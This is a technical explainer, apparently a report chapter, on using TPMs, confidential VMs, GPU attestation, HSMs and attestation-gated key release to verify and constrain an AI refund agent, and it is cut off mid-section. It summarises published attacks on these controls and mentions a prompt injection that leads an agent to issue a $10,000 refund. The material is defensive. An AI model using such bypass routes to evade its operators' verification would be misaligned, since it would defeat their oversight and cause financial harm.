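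To keep that record, it is better to put each prompt's hash in the quote field that carries the verifier's nonce than to extend a PCR with every prompt. With the PCR method, at 10,000 requests a day, the log that the verifier has to replay would grow by 10,000 entries a day until the server restarted. The IETF draft standard *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a common structure for recording agents' conversations, with evidence of how the system made the record.

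### Binding an agent's action to a quote

Sokolov tried this kind of binding in a small experiment on one workstation, using swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM.

1. A script simulated a measured boot by extending PCRs 0 to 3. PCR 3 received a labelled digest that stood in for the model's measurement.
2. The script created an artificial record of an authorised agent action and its outcome.
3. It combined a SHA-256 hash of the outcome with the verifier's nonce and put the result in the quote's *qualifying data*, the field that normally holds the nonce alone.
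4. The emulated TPM signed the quote with its attestation key.
5. A simple verifier checked the signature and the qualifying data, then compared the PCRs with values saved from a good run.

Sokolov tested four cases:

| Case | What the verifier found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approved state and a fresh nonce | Valid signature, matching PCRs | Attested |
| A different digest in PCR 3, as if someone had swapped the model | Valid signature, different PCRs | Contested |
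| The quote from the good run, sent again after a new challenge | Wrong nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with the quote from the good run | Outcome doesn't fit the quote | Rejected |

For the refund agent, the fourth case would be someone changing a record from "held for review" to "paid" and attaching a genuine quote. The contested case matters most to Sokolov, because the action record still looks authorised while the register shows a different model. The proposed scheme also has separate authorisation verdicts (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate), but every action in the experiment was authorised.

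The most important caveat is that an emulated TPM is not a hardware root of trust. An administrator can read the emulator's keys or change its registers, so the experiment shows that the messages fit together and nothing about resistance to such an attacker. Sokolov states this plainly and lists four other limits:

- The verifier didn't check any manufacturer's certificates and was much simpler than a real one.
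- The action record was artificial.
- The match between these verdicts and the draft standards for attestation results is provisional.
- The experiment covered one way for evidence to expire, a replayed quote, and never measured an actual model.

Two further problems would remain on real hardware. As with boot measurements, a compromised loader could send the approved digest while loading another model. Software also chooses the qualifying data, so a compromised agent could have the TPM sign a false outcome. The binding stops anyone from changing the outcome after the quote, but whether the outcome was accurate when signed depends on measured code. The register would also need to change, because real servers use PCR 3 for add-in devices.

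The binding also doesn't show that the model would give the same answer again, because many models generate text partly at random. Sokolov notes that repeating a run exactly would require recording the sampling settings and the random-number generator's state, then using the same numerical software and hardware.

### When the cloud host isn't trusted

All of these measurements depend on a kernel that a hostile hypervisor could alter in memory. A *confidential virtual machine* protects against this. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key the host can't read, and prevents the host from changing that memory unnoticed. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

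Attestation starts when the host creates the virtual machine and the processor hashes its initial contents to produce a *launch measurement*. Software inside the machine can later request a report and add 64 bytes of its own data, usually a hash of the verifier's nonce and of a public key created inside the machine. The processor signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer can then open an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine, or a key server can release secrets to it.

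The launch measurement may cover little more than the virtual firmware. It doesn't identify an agent that starts later, and memory encryption doesn't protect that agent from an administrator inside the virtual machine. File measurements are therefore still needed alongside confidential computing.

| Evidence | Holds against a hostile hypervisor | Covers the rest of the boot | Identifies the agent's files |
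|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual TPM that the provider runs | No | Yes | With IMA or dm-verity |
| Launch measurement alone | Yes | Only what the host loaded at launch | Rarely |
| Launch measurement and a virtual TPM protected inside the confidential machine | Yes | Yes | With IMA or dm-verity |

The third arrangement works because the launch measurement covers the virtual TPM's code. The verifier can confirm that the processor started a genuine virtual TPM, then use that TPM's quotes to check everything that loads afterwards.

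Each kind of machine needs its own verification code. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that the open-source verifier Trustee treats Intel and AMD machines as four platforms, because it distinguishes machines running directly on hardware from those in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The code for each platform reads data that an attacker may have written, and a flaw in it can compromise the verifier's results for every platform.

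In their alternative, each machine names a small verification program along with its evidence. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox and checks the program's hash against an approved value. For AMD reports, this added less than 3 milliseconds when the verifier's host handled the cryptography. An organization that uses one cloud provider may not need such a system, but it should confirm that its verifier supports that provider's exact format.

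Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also applied the method to software containers. A confidential machine's evidence can include the hash of a policy that lists the permitted container images, commands and debugging settings. Trustee reports only the hash, while the researchers' program outputs the policy's contents, so an operator could see directly whether the machine allows any container besides the refund agent's.

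### Attesting the GPU

A confidential virtual machine on its own protects only the memory attached to the main processor. A large model usually runs on a GPU, where the host could still read or alter the weights and the replies. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that blocks this access and lets the GPU attest to its identity, firmware version and security settings. The virtual machine and the GPU then encrypt the data they exchange.

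Because the GPU's report doesn't identify the model, software in the confidential machine has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU. The verifier has to check that software's own measurement before trusting the hash. It also needs evidence that the GPU's report and the confidential machine's report come from the same system. Otherwise, an attacker could present a genuine report from a protected GPU while running the model on an unprotected one.

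### Omega

Omega, built by Bodea and colleagues, combines these pieces for AI agents. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and uses privilege levels in AMD's processors to separate them. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages agents at the next, and the agents and model at the lowest. This prevents a compromised agent from altering the software that measures it, a protection that an ordinary confidential virtual machine lacks.

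Attestation in Omega has three phases.

1. *Platform initialisation.* The processor measures the monitor, which contains a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM records the firmware and the management software as they load, and start-up continues only if both match approved values. Omega then attests the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it.
2. *Platform attestation.* The user sends a nonce. Omega requests a report from the processor that includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. The user checks everything and sets up an encrypted connection with that key. This happens once per user.
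3. *Agent execution.* On an application's first run, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy from a registry, measures them and keeps the measurements in protected memory. After each task, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in a report for the user.

Bodea and colleagues call this *differential attestation*, because each report requires new measurements only for what has changed. Their timings, averaged over 100 runs, show the saving:

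| Part | Time to attest |
|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

For 100 requests, attesting everything each time would take about 43 minutes. Attesting the fixed parts once, and only the input and output for each request, would take about 46 seconds.

Sharing one confidential machine also made agents faster to start. Bodea and colleagues report that booting a separate confidential machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, and that Omega started an agent 181 times faster. Each step of an agent's work took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines, but 36% more time on average than with ordinary containers, which have no such protection. These comparisons exclude the time needed for measurements.

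Bodea and colleagues tested the prototype without the privilege levels or the measured start-up, which together form a central part of the design. They estimated from a separate test that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time. The performance figures are therefore plausible, but the tests don't show whether the isolation would withstand a compromised agent.

An automated prover also checked Omega's attestation protocol and proved that if a report passes verification, a genuine Omega system produced the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry. It covers only the design of the messages, so it can't rule out bugs in the code. Omega also doesn't defend against components that are compromised after they are measured.

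### TRACE

Omega defines its own report format, which another company's verifier wouldn't be able to parse. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common format. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of the specification.

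*TRACE v0.1* (2026) is a developer preview that may change before version 1.0, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. A TRACE record is a single signed document in the Entity Attestation Token format, an internet standard. TRACE supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. The page describes each field as independently verifiable, but hardware evidence supports some fields much better than others.

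| Part of the record | What it contains | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Hardware platform and measurement | The manufacturer and the hardware |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforces them | That the measured software applies the rules |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Whoever computed the hash |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls and their number | That the agent had no other way to act |
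| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | The operator's choice of label |
| Build provenance | How and where someone built the software | The build service |

The model field in the example record on PyPI gives a hash of Claude Sonnet 4.6's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. A company that uses the model over the internet can't compute that hash, and the measurement of its own virtual machine contains no information about Anthropic's servers. The company would have to rely on Anthropic's statement that the hash is correct.

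TRACE defines the format of the record, how to anchor it in a public log and how to verify it. Other software enforces policies. PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* describes the project's own example of such software, which checks calls agents make through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. This software hashes the policy files when it starts and signs each record with a key that stays inside the protected environment.

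The vendor, OPAQUE (2026), goes further in its August announcement, quoting its chief executive as saying that companies can control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". A tool transcript can support this only for calls that pass through the measured software. If the refund agent could also reach the payment service directly, it could issue a refund that doesn't appear in the record, so the operator has to block every other route. The Agentic AI Foundation is more careful, noting that this kind of evidence doesn't show that a policy is the right one.

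Evidence of adoption is limited. The Linux Foundation's announcement reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated build systems often download the same package many times, so the figure doesn't measure how many organisations use it. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

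### Agent Manifest

A TRACE record describes a run of an agent, while Agent Manifest, which OPAQUE released in June 2026, describes the approved agent. Agent Manifest builds on the Agent Governance Toolkit, whose creator, Imran Siddique, moved from Microsoft to OPAQUE and led the new project.

PyPI's *Agent Manifest SDK* lists ten items that a signed manifest can cover. Four match components of the refund agent: the system prompt, the policy rules, the tool descriptions and the model. The others are the agent's reference documents, its approved memory, a record of its decisions, the chain of people and agents that delegated authority to it, its software supply chain and any human approvals. Also covering reference documents and memory is useful because altering either can change an agent's decisions without changing its code.

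The software counts a TPM as level 1 hardware protection, AMD and Intel confidential machines as level 2, and OPAQUE's own runtime as level 3. The top level warrants some caution because the company that sells the product also wrote the scale. Unless the operator requires at least level 1, the automatic setting can fall back to software with no hardware protection.

In the example published by OPAQUE (2026), the developer supplies the hashes for the manifest, and the software then adds a hash of the manifest to the hardware's record. The hardware can therefore attest that the server held a particular list of approved components, but not that the running agent matches the list. To show that, measured software must also hash the actual prompt, policy and tools and compare them with the manifest. Without this step, an intruder could leave the manifest in place and run a different refund tool,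 so the example does not establish OPAQUE's broader claim that an altered agent can no longer pass as an approved one.

Agent Manifest treats hosted models more realistically than TRACE's example does. It identifies a local model by its hash but a model on a provider's servers only by its version. Its example lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 by name and version number, without a hash.

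## Protecting keys with an HSM and releasing them only to attested machines

A hardware security module (HSM) stores keys and uses them on request, but it doesn't measure the computer that sends the request. An altered refund tool with the right credentials gets the same signature as the approved one, so signing an agent's actions with a key in an HSM doesn't show that the agent is intact.

The terminology adds to the confusion. *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (Fiset, Ounsworth et al., 2026) defines HSMs broadly enough to include smartcards, USB tokens and TPMs. A TPM can report on its server because the firmware and kernel send it measurements, but they don't send any to the HSM that a company keeps in a rack or rents from a cloud provider.

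### Keys that belong in an HSM

An HSM is still the right place for several of the shop's keys:

- *The release key* signs manifests and new versions of the agent. The shop needs it a few times a month, so a second engineer can approve each signature.
- *The verifier's key* signs the verdicts that the payment service relies on. An intruder with a copy could declare any server healthy.
- *The agent's identity key* signs the agent's requests to other services, perhaps thousands a day, with nobody watching.

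In each case, the HSM prevents an intruder from copying the key. An intruder on the server can request signatures only until the operator closes the account, whereas a key copied from a file works until every relying party stops accepting it. The HSM helps least with the agent's key, because no person reviews the requests an intruder could make before the account is closed.

### Proving that a key can't leave the device

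A verifier can't tell from a signature alone whether the private key is in an HSM or in a file on a laptop. *Key attestation* lets it tell the difference. The HSM signs a statement about a key it holds, using a separate attestation key whose certificate normally chains back to the manufacturer.

Manufacturers and cloud providers already offer this in their own formats. Thales' *Verifying HSM Authenticity or Key Attestation* describes a unique key that Thales creates and certifies inside each Luna HSM during manufacture. The HSM uses that key to sign confirmations that it holds a particular RSA key and has always protected it. Google's Cloud HSM signs its statement when it creates a key, according to a copy of Google's documentation published by Pulumi, which makes cloud-configuration tools. Google's *Verifying attestations* explains how to download the statement with its certificates.

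Fiset and colleagues propose a common format so that one verifier could check HSMs from different vendors. Several of the format's claims about a key come from PKCS #11, a standard programming interface for HSMs.

| Claim | What it reports | What the shop should require |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Whether the HSM generated the key or someone imported it | Generated in the HSM |
| Extractable | Whether anyone can export the key now | No |
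| Never-extractable | Whether export has been impossible for the key's whole life | Yes |
| Sensitive | Whether the HSM refuses to release the key unencrypted | Yes |
| Purpose | Which operations the key can perform | Signing only |

The shop needs to know whether the key could ever be exported, as well as whether it can be exported now. An engineer could export a key, keep a copy and then turn export off, and the copy would still work.

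In the IETF draft, a program called the *presenter* requests the evidence and passes it to the verifier. The presenter chooses which claims to include, so a compromised presenter could leave out the claim that a key is extractable. The shop's verifier should reject evidence that is missing a required claim. It should also check freshness with a nonce it supplies itself, not with the HSM's timestamp, because HSM clocks are often wrong.

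Under the draft, the verifier has to trust the HSM to report its keys correctly. The draft deliberately doesn't make the HSM prove that it holds a key by using that key. If the HSM signed a challenge with the refund key, an attacker might craft a challenge that also worked as a refund order.

The format isn't final. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists version 8, dated 30 October 2026, as a working group document. A companion draft by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), *Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests*, lets a certificate request include this kind of evidence, so a certificate authority can check where a key is before certifying it. An IETF area director began evaluating the companion draft in August.

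### What FIPS 140-3 certification covers

HSM vendors usually support their security claims with a FIPS 140-3 certificate. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that stores keys and performs cryptography. The standard has four levels and covers areas such as authentication, firmware security, physical security and self-tests (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*). Accredited laboratories test each module, and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Standards*).

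A "FIPS validated" product doesn't necessarily protect its keys in hardware, because Level 1 requires no particular physical protection and software alone can pass it. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals, according to SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software. *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* lists Microsoft's cloud HSM at Level 3.

An HSM's own report of its FIPS mode isn't enough either. Fiset and colleagues note that a device can run in a mode consistent with Level 3 but be certified only to Level 2. Some devices may also offer a FIPS mode even though the vendor never submitted that model for validation. The shop has to look up the certificate and read any conditions on it. It should also check the FIPS version, because NIST scheduled certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, the last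 date for using those modules in new systems.

Even a current certificate does not cover all the code that can affect the keys. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a blog post based on a collection of public FIPS records, found that certified modules often depend on bootloaders and update software outside the certified boundary. Several use U-Boot, an open-source bootloader. Researchers at the security company Binarly recently found that U-Boot's firmware signature check used sound cryptography but had flaws in the code that decides which bytes to check.

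A certificate may list the vendor's version of U-Boot without showing whether that version has the flaws. Customers can rarely check for themselves, because vendors almost never publish HSM firmware and often encrypt it. The blog's author advises Binarly, so he has an interest in the subject, but the limits he describes are visible in the public records. A serious flaw in this code could let an attacker extract keys or make the HSM issue false key attestations. The shop should ask its vendor whether anyone has examined the released firmware, since a list of component versions wouldn't show that.

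### Google's signed refunds

Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, apply HSM signing to an agent much like the shop's. In their design, each refund goes through five steps:

1. The agent writes the refund as a structured record and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. It sends the hash to Google's key service, using the ordinary credentials of its cloud account.
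3. The HSM signs the hash and returns the signature.
4. A guard in front of the database recomputes the hash and checks the signature before saving the refund.
5. A separate audit program keeps rechecking the saved refunds.

If someone with access to the database changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and the audit program raises an alert. This clearly improves on the usual arrangement, in which all agents share one database login and nobody can tell which one wrote a row.

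A valid signature proves that someone with permission to use the key asked for a signature on that refund's hash, but not that unaltered code made the request. The HSM receives only the 32-byte hash, so it can't enforce a limit that would allow a $149 refund but block a $10,000 one.

| What happens | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a saved refund | Yes |
| An intruder writes a refund without access to the agent's credentials | Yes |
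| An altered refund tool requests a signature for $10,000 | No |
| A customer's hidden instructions persuade the approved agent to refund $10,000 | No |
| Another program uses the agent's credentials | No |
| Someone submits a copy of a signed refund | Only if each refund has a unique number and the guard rejects repeats |

Saboo and Dong assume that an attacker can trick the model, so in addition to signatures they put a gateway with fixed rules in front of the database. The gateway can stop a tricked agent, but it can stop an administrator on the agent's server only if it runs on another machine and is the only route to the database.

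Two details of the example need care in a real deployment. The downloadable demonstration replaces the HSM with an ordinary secret used both to sign refunds and to verify them, so the database guard could forge any refund it is supposed to verify. The account in the sample command looks like one that Google creates for a whole project rather than for one agent, so an operator who copies the command should check what else can use that account.

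The main weakness is that the agent always has permission to sign, whatever state its server is in. Making that permission depend on the server's measurements would remove much of this weakness.

### Sealing a secret to a TPM

A TPM can apply this kind of condition without outside help. *Sealing* encrypts a secret so that only one particular TPM can recover it, and only while chosen platform configuration registers (PCRs) hold approved values:

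release the secret only if H(current PCR values) = H(approved PCR values)

In the earlier toy example, an approved start-up leaves the register at 8, and the TPM releases the secret. If the server starts an altered kernel, the register ends at 18 and the TPM doesn't release the secret. The TPM makes the comparison itself, so an administrator can't skip it or edit the result. Moving the disk to another server doesn't help an attacker, because that server's TPM can't decrypt the secret.

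A TPM can seal only a small amount of data, typically up to 128 bytes, so the shop would encrypt the agent's disk with an ordinary key and seal that key.

Sealing checks the registers only when software requests the key. An intruder who becomes administrator after start-up, without changing any measured file, could request the key again and receive it. To prevent this, the start-up code can extend one of the registers as soon as it has the key. Extending the toy register with 1 changes it from 8 to 81, and the TPM then refuses every request for the key until the server restarts.

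The disk key is still in the server's memory, where an administrator may be able to read it. The shop can avoid exposing its signing key this way by keeping it inside the TPM and applying the same condition each time the key is used.

### Releasing a model's key, step by step

A TPM releases a key based on values configured on that one machine. With many servers, keeping the keys in a central service that releases them only after receiving a valid attestation report is easier. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this arrangement for companies that run another firm's secret model on their own hardware. The model stays encrypted until a *key broker service* has evidence that the receiving machine is a genuine confidential virtual machine running the expected software.

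For the refund agent, a release could work like this:

1. *Preparation.* The release engineer encrypts the model's weights and gives the decryption key to the key service, along with a list of approved measurements. The encrypted weights can go on any disk.
2. *Request.* The confidential virtual machine starts, and a small program inside it asks the key service for the model's key. The service replies with a nonce.
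3. *Evidence.* The program creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory. It then obtains a report from the processor that includes a hash of the nonce and the temporary public key, together with evidence about the GPU and the software that has loaded.
4. *Verification.* The verifier checks the signatures, the nonce, the firmware versions and the measurements, and confirms that debugging is off.
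5. *Decision.* The key service checks that its policy lets a machine with those measurements have this model's key.
6. *Release.* The service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. *Use.* The program recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The temporary key pair prevents a relay attack, in which an intruder forwards a healthy machine's report to the key service to get the model's key on a different machine. The intruder would still receive the service's reply, but only the healthy machine can decrypt it.

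An HSM can protect the key service's master key, which encrypts all the model keys the service stores. But an attacker who takes over the key service can ask the HSM to decrypt any of them, just as an attacker on the agent's server could ask for signatures. The shop should therefore run the key service on a separate machine with few administrators, and attest that machine too.

For the refund agent, controlling the right to sign matters more than controlling the model's key. An intruder without the model's key could still run a different model, but the payment service would reject its unsigned refunds. The shop would replace the agent's permanent signing permission with one that the key service grants for, say, ten minutes after each valid attestation report. The permission should work only with a private key inside the attested machine, since an administrator could copy an ordinary access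 token and use it elsewhere.

### Withholding the key instead of raising an alarm

When a key depends on attestation, a server that starts with an altered refund tool never receives permission to sign, provided that the measurements cover the tool. The server therefore can't pay refunds, even if nobody is available to respond. If a verifier only raises alarms, an altered server can do damage until somebody reacts. With a verifier that polls once a minute, an intruder could send hundreds of refunds before the first alarm.

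This works only if the payment service rejects every unsigned refund. If an old login still works without a signature, the intruder can use it instead.

No later check can take back a key that the server already has. What an intruder keeps depends on what the server received:

| Arrangement | What the server receives | What an intruder may keep after the operator cuts the server off |
|---|---|---|
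| HSM key with permanent credentials | Permission to request signatures | Refunds already signed |
| Disk key sealed to a TPM | The key | The key and any copied data it decrypts |
| Model key from a key service | The key | The key and any copied weights it decrypts |
| Signing permission renewed every ten minutes | Temporary permission | Refunds already signed |

The shop can encrypt the next version of the model with a new key, but that won't protect weights an intruder has already copied. Temporary signing permission limits the damage better because it expires by itself. After an incident, the shop still has to review the refunds the server signed, since their signatures remain valid.

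Expiry doesn't stop an intruder who changes only the memory of a running program, because the server still passes every renewal.

### Updates, outages and lost keys

When keys are tied to measurements, a routine update can lock the shop out of its own system. If the engineer forgets to approve the new measurements first, all ten servers could restart after the update and fail to get their keys. Updating one server before the others would reveal the mistake while nine still work. The engineer also has to remove the old version from the approved list afterwards, because any version on the list can still get the keys.

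TPM sealing is harder to manage because each server stores its own approved values. The engineer can reseal the disk key to the new values before each restart. A simpler method is to seal it to a public key, so the TPM accepts any set of PCR values the release engineer has signed. Both sealing and key services are also harder for cloud customers, because the provider may update firmware that the customer measures but doesn't control.

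Most operators keep a recovery key in case an update fails. Anyone who has it can bypass the check and decrypt the disk, whatever software the server is running. The shop should store the key offline and require two people to use it.

The key service can also become a single point of failure. If it is unavailable 0.1% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes a month. Servers that already have the model's key can keep running during an outage, but a server that restarts can't load the model. With ten-minute signing permissions, refunds stop within ten minutes of the start of an outage. Longer permissions would keep refunds going longer but give an intruder more time. NVIDIA lists deliberate disruption among the risks its design doesn't cover, because whoever runs the machines can always shut them down.

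Running several copies of the key service reduces the risk of an outage, but each copy needs access to the master key, which nobody can export in the ordinary way. HSM vendors usually solve this by letting one HSM pass keys to another in encrypted form. Fiset and colleagues designed their evidence format partly so that existing HSMs could check that a new one is genuine and has current firmware before it joins their group. The shop should add the second HSM before it needs one, because if its only HSM fails without a backup, the shop loses everything encrypted under the master key.

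## Where hardware-backed evidence falls short

The payment service can receive a report with a genuine hardware signature, the right nonce and approved measurements, and still pay refunds for an agent that someone has altered or misled. Hardware-backed attestation assumes that the software hasn't changed since it was measured, that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection, that the hardware and firmware work as designed, and that the approved software was safe to approve, and any of these assumptions can be false.

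### Fresh signatures on old measurements

A nonce limits the age of a signature but not the age of the measurements it covers. When the payment service acts on a quote,

age of measurement = (time of use − time of quote) + (time of quote − time of measurement)

A newer quote shortens the time between the quote and its use, but lengthens the time between the measurement and the quote by the same amount, so the total stays the same. Suppose the refund agent's server starts on 1 March and loads the refund tool a minute later. A quote from noon on 20 March may be two seconds old when the payment service relies on it, but the measurement of the refund tool is 19 days old, even with polling every second.

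In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (2008), Bratus, D’Cunha and colleagues demonstrated on PCs with TPMs that a program can be altered undetected after it is measured. "TOCTOU" stands for "time of check to time of use". They assumed an attacker who could exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel. After the start-up software measured a small login program, they changed the running copy to accept wrong passwords, and later restored the original. The TPM's registers held the approved values throughout, and a new measurement after the restoration would also have matched.

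The TPM standard guarantees only that measurements are correct at loading, so TPM makers had nothing to patch. Bratus and colleagues proposed changing the processor so that it raises an alert whenever something writes to measured memory, and the TPM can then respond. They built a software prototype with the Xen hypervisor in place of the new hardware. The idea suits compiled programs, whose instructions rarely change once loaded. It would be harder to apply to the refund agent, because Python constantly rewrites the memory that holds its functions and variables.

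*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) addresses malware that comes and goes between checks. In one example, malware on a city's energy sensors falsifies readings and then restores the approved software just before the scheduled check. The proposed remedy, RATA, adds a small circuit that records when the device's program memory last changed. Software can't rewrite the record, and the device's authenticated report includes it, so the verifier learns how long the current program has been in place. One version needs a secure clock, while the other works without one but has to authenticate the verifier's requests.

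RATA detects changes but doesn't prevent them. It is also designed for very small devices that have about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory and store programs and data separately. In a Python agent, the processor treats the refund limit and even the bytecode as data, which RATA doesn't monitor.

A simpler remedy for the shop is to restart its servers regularly from a read-only, verified image. This removes any change that exists only in memory, and a daily restart limits the age of the measurements to 24 hours. An intruder can still return through the same flaw unless the shop has fixed it.

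### Genuine evidence from another machine

The key-release procedure described earlier binds a machine's report to a temporary key pair, so an intruder can't forward a healthy machine's report and use the reply. This works only while the private key stays inside the healthy machine.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if it leaks. They studied *attested TLS*, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. Some versions send the evidence during the handshake, while the two sides are still agreeing on keys, and others send it once the encrypted connection is ready. The researchers tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake, using ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. None reliably prevented a relay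 attack, in which the client checks a healthy machine's evidence but sends its data to a different machine.

The attacker first needs the temporary private key. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, obtaining it requires physical access or an advanced attack that leaks secrets from the processor. Sardar and colleagues add that poor random numbers could make the key guessable, and point to a defect in AMD's Zen 5 processors that sometimes produced such numbers. They don't claim that anyone has obtained a key this way.

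| Affected product | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | New design with stronger binding |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisory on 29 July; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Privasys's TLS libraries | Moved attestation to after the handshake on 4 September |
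| Confidential Computing Consortium's sample code | Archived on 22 July |

Oina and Miladinovic explain in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI's evidence used to be tied to the server's public key but not to each session. The new design reaches what they call Level 2, which in Sardar's scheme means the evidence is bound to the keys that protect the handshake. Level 3 would bind it to the keys that protect the application's data, but Sardar and colleagues doubt that evidence sent during the handshake can ever be firmly bound to those keys.

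Some related flaws were ordinary mistakes in the software that checks evidence, which better hardware would not have prevented. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its verifier for AMD machines could accept evidence with an empty binding field. Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies Contrast generates could fail to detect some substituted software images.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hasn't settled the matter. Sardar's document is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and doesn't represent an IETF position. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026), a July draft, compares the options in an attempt to build consensus in the IETF's working group on attestation transport. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn on 23 July, but its successor, Sheffer (2026), *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, was still active in August. The successor adds a second attestation after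 the handshake. Sardar and colleagues accept that this may stop relay attacks, but see no reason to keep the first attestation if the second is used. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that the working group is making formal verification part of its process.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the flaw they report has a severity score of 7.5, while most published attacks on the processors score below 6. The comparison is a little unfair because some physical attacks have no score, since vendors consider them out of scope, and an attacker might need one of those attacks to get the temporary key.

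As a precaution, the shop can request evidence after the handshake, bound to a secret that only the two ends of that session share. It can also keep a list of its own processors' identifiers and reject reports from any other processor. The list is easy to compile for ten servers the shop owns, but a cloud customer would need the provider to supply the identifiers.

### Attacks from the host's own software

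A confidential virtual machine is supposed to be safe from the hypervisor and the boot firmware beneath it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an attacker who controlled both could break that protection on AMD's SEV-SNP without physical access to the server. The attacker could read and change a customer's memory, switch on debugging and forge attestation reports.

They told AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes for four series of EPYC server processors that November and December, and listed them in an advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the following April. The advisory's description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its table also covers older processors, so operators should go by the table.

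The table also gives the lowest firmware value a verifier should accept for each series, such as 0x1C for the EPYC 9004. The verifier has to enforce this minimum, or an attacker could keep one server on old firmware and use it to forge reports. AMD derives the signing key partly from the firmware version, so old firmware shouldn't be able to sign as a newer version.

Fabricked was one of several attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) and *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) both broke it from a malicious hypervisor, and *STALEUS* read and wrote memory inside a fully attested machine. *Mior* (2026) describes another way to forge reports, which requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware. Khandelwal writes in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor but can't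 forge reports. Operators will probably have to raise their minimum firmware values repeatedly.

The shorter list for Intel is weak evidence that its processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered analysing Intel too, but gave up because the relevant checks are proprietary and undocumented.

People other than the provider's staff might also control a hypervisor. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes Januscape, a flaw that had been in Linux's KVM hypervisor for 16 years and let one customer's virtual machine break out into the host. Fabricked and Mior would still require control of the boot firmware, which is harder to get.

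### Attacks on the memory hardware

Two recent attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used equipment that cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). It undermines the assumption that encrypted memory hides its contents. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses $159 of parts that take a few minutes to install, and exploits the lack of any guarantee that the processor reads back the latest version of what it wrote to memory.

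| Attack | Access required | What the attacker could read or forge | Affected products | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host's software | Secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the host's software | On Intel TDX, private memory and attestation reports; more limited effects on AMD | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Outside their threat models |

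An attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key, and use that key on another machine to sign a report with any measurements they like. The key's certificate remains valid until the manufacturer revokes it. A verifier that accepts any genuine processor would therefore accept the forged report, but one that accepts only the operator's own processors would reject it. The Hacker News reported that stolen keys could also compromise NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode, letting an attacker run a model without protection while appearing to protect it.

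DDRop can produce a similar result without stealing a key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and gives it the launch measurement of an approved one, and the processor then signs that measurement. This attack worked even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode, although reading another customer's memory worked only in the default mode.

### When vendors exclude physical attacks

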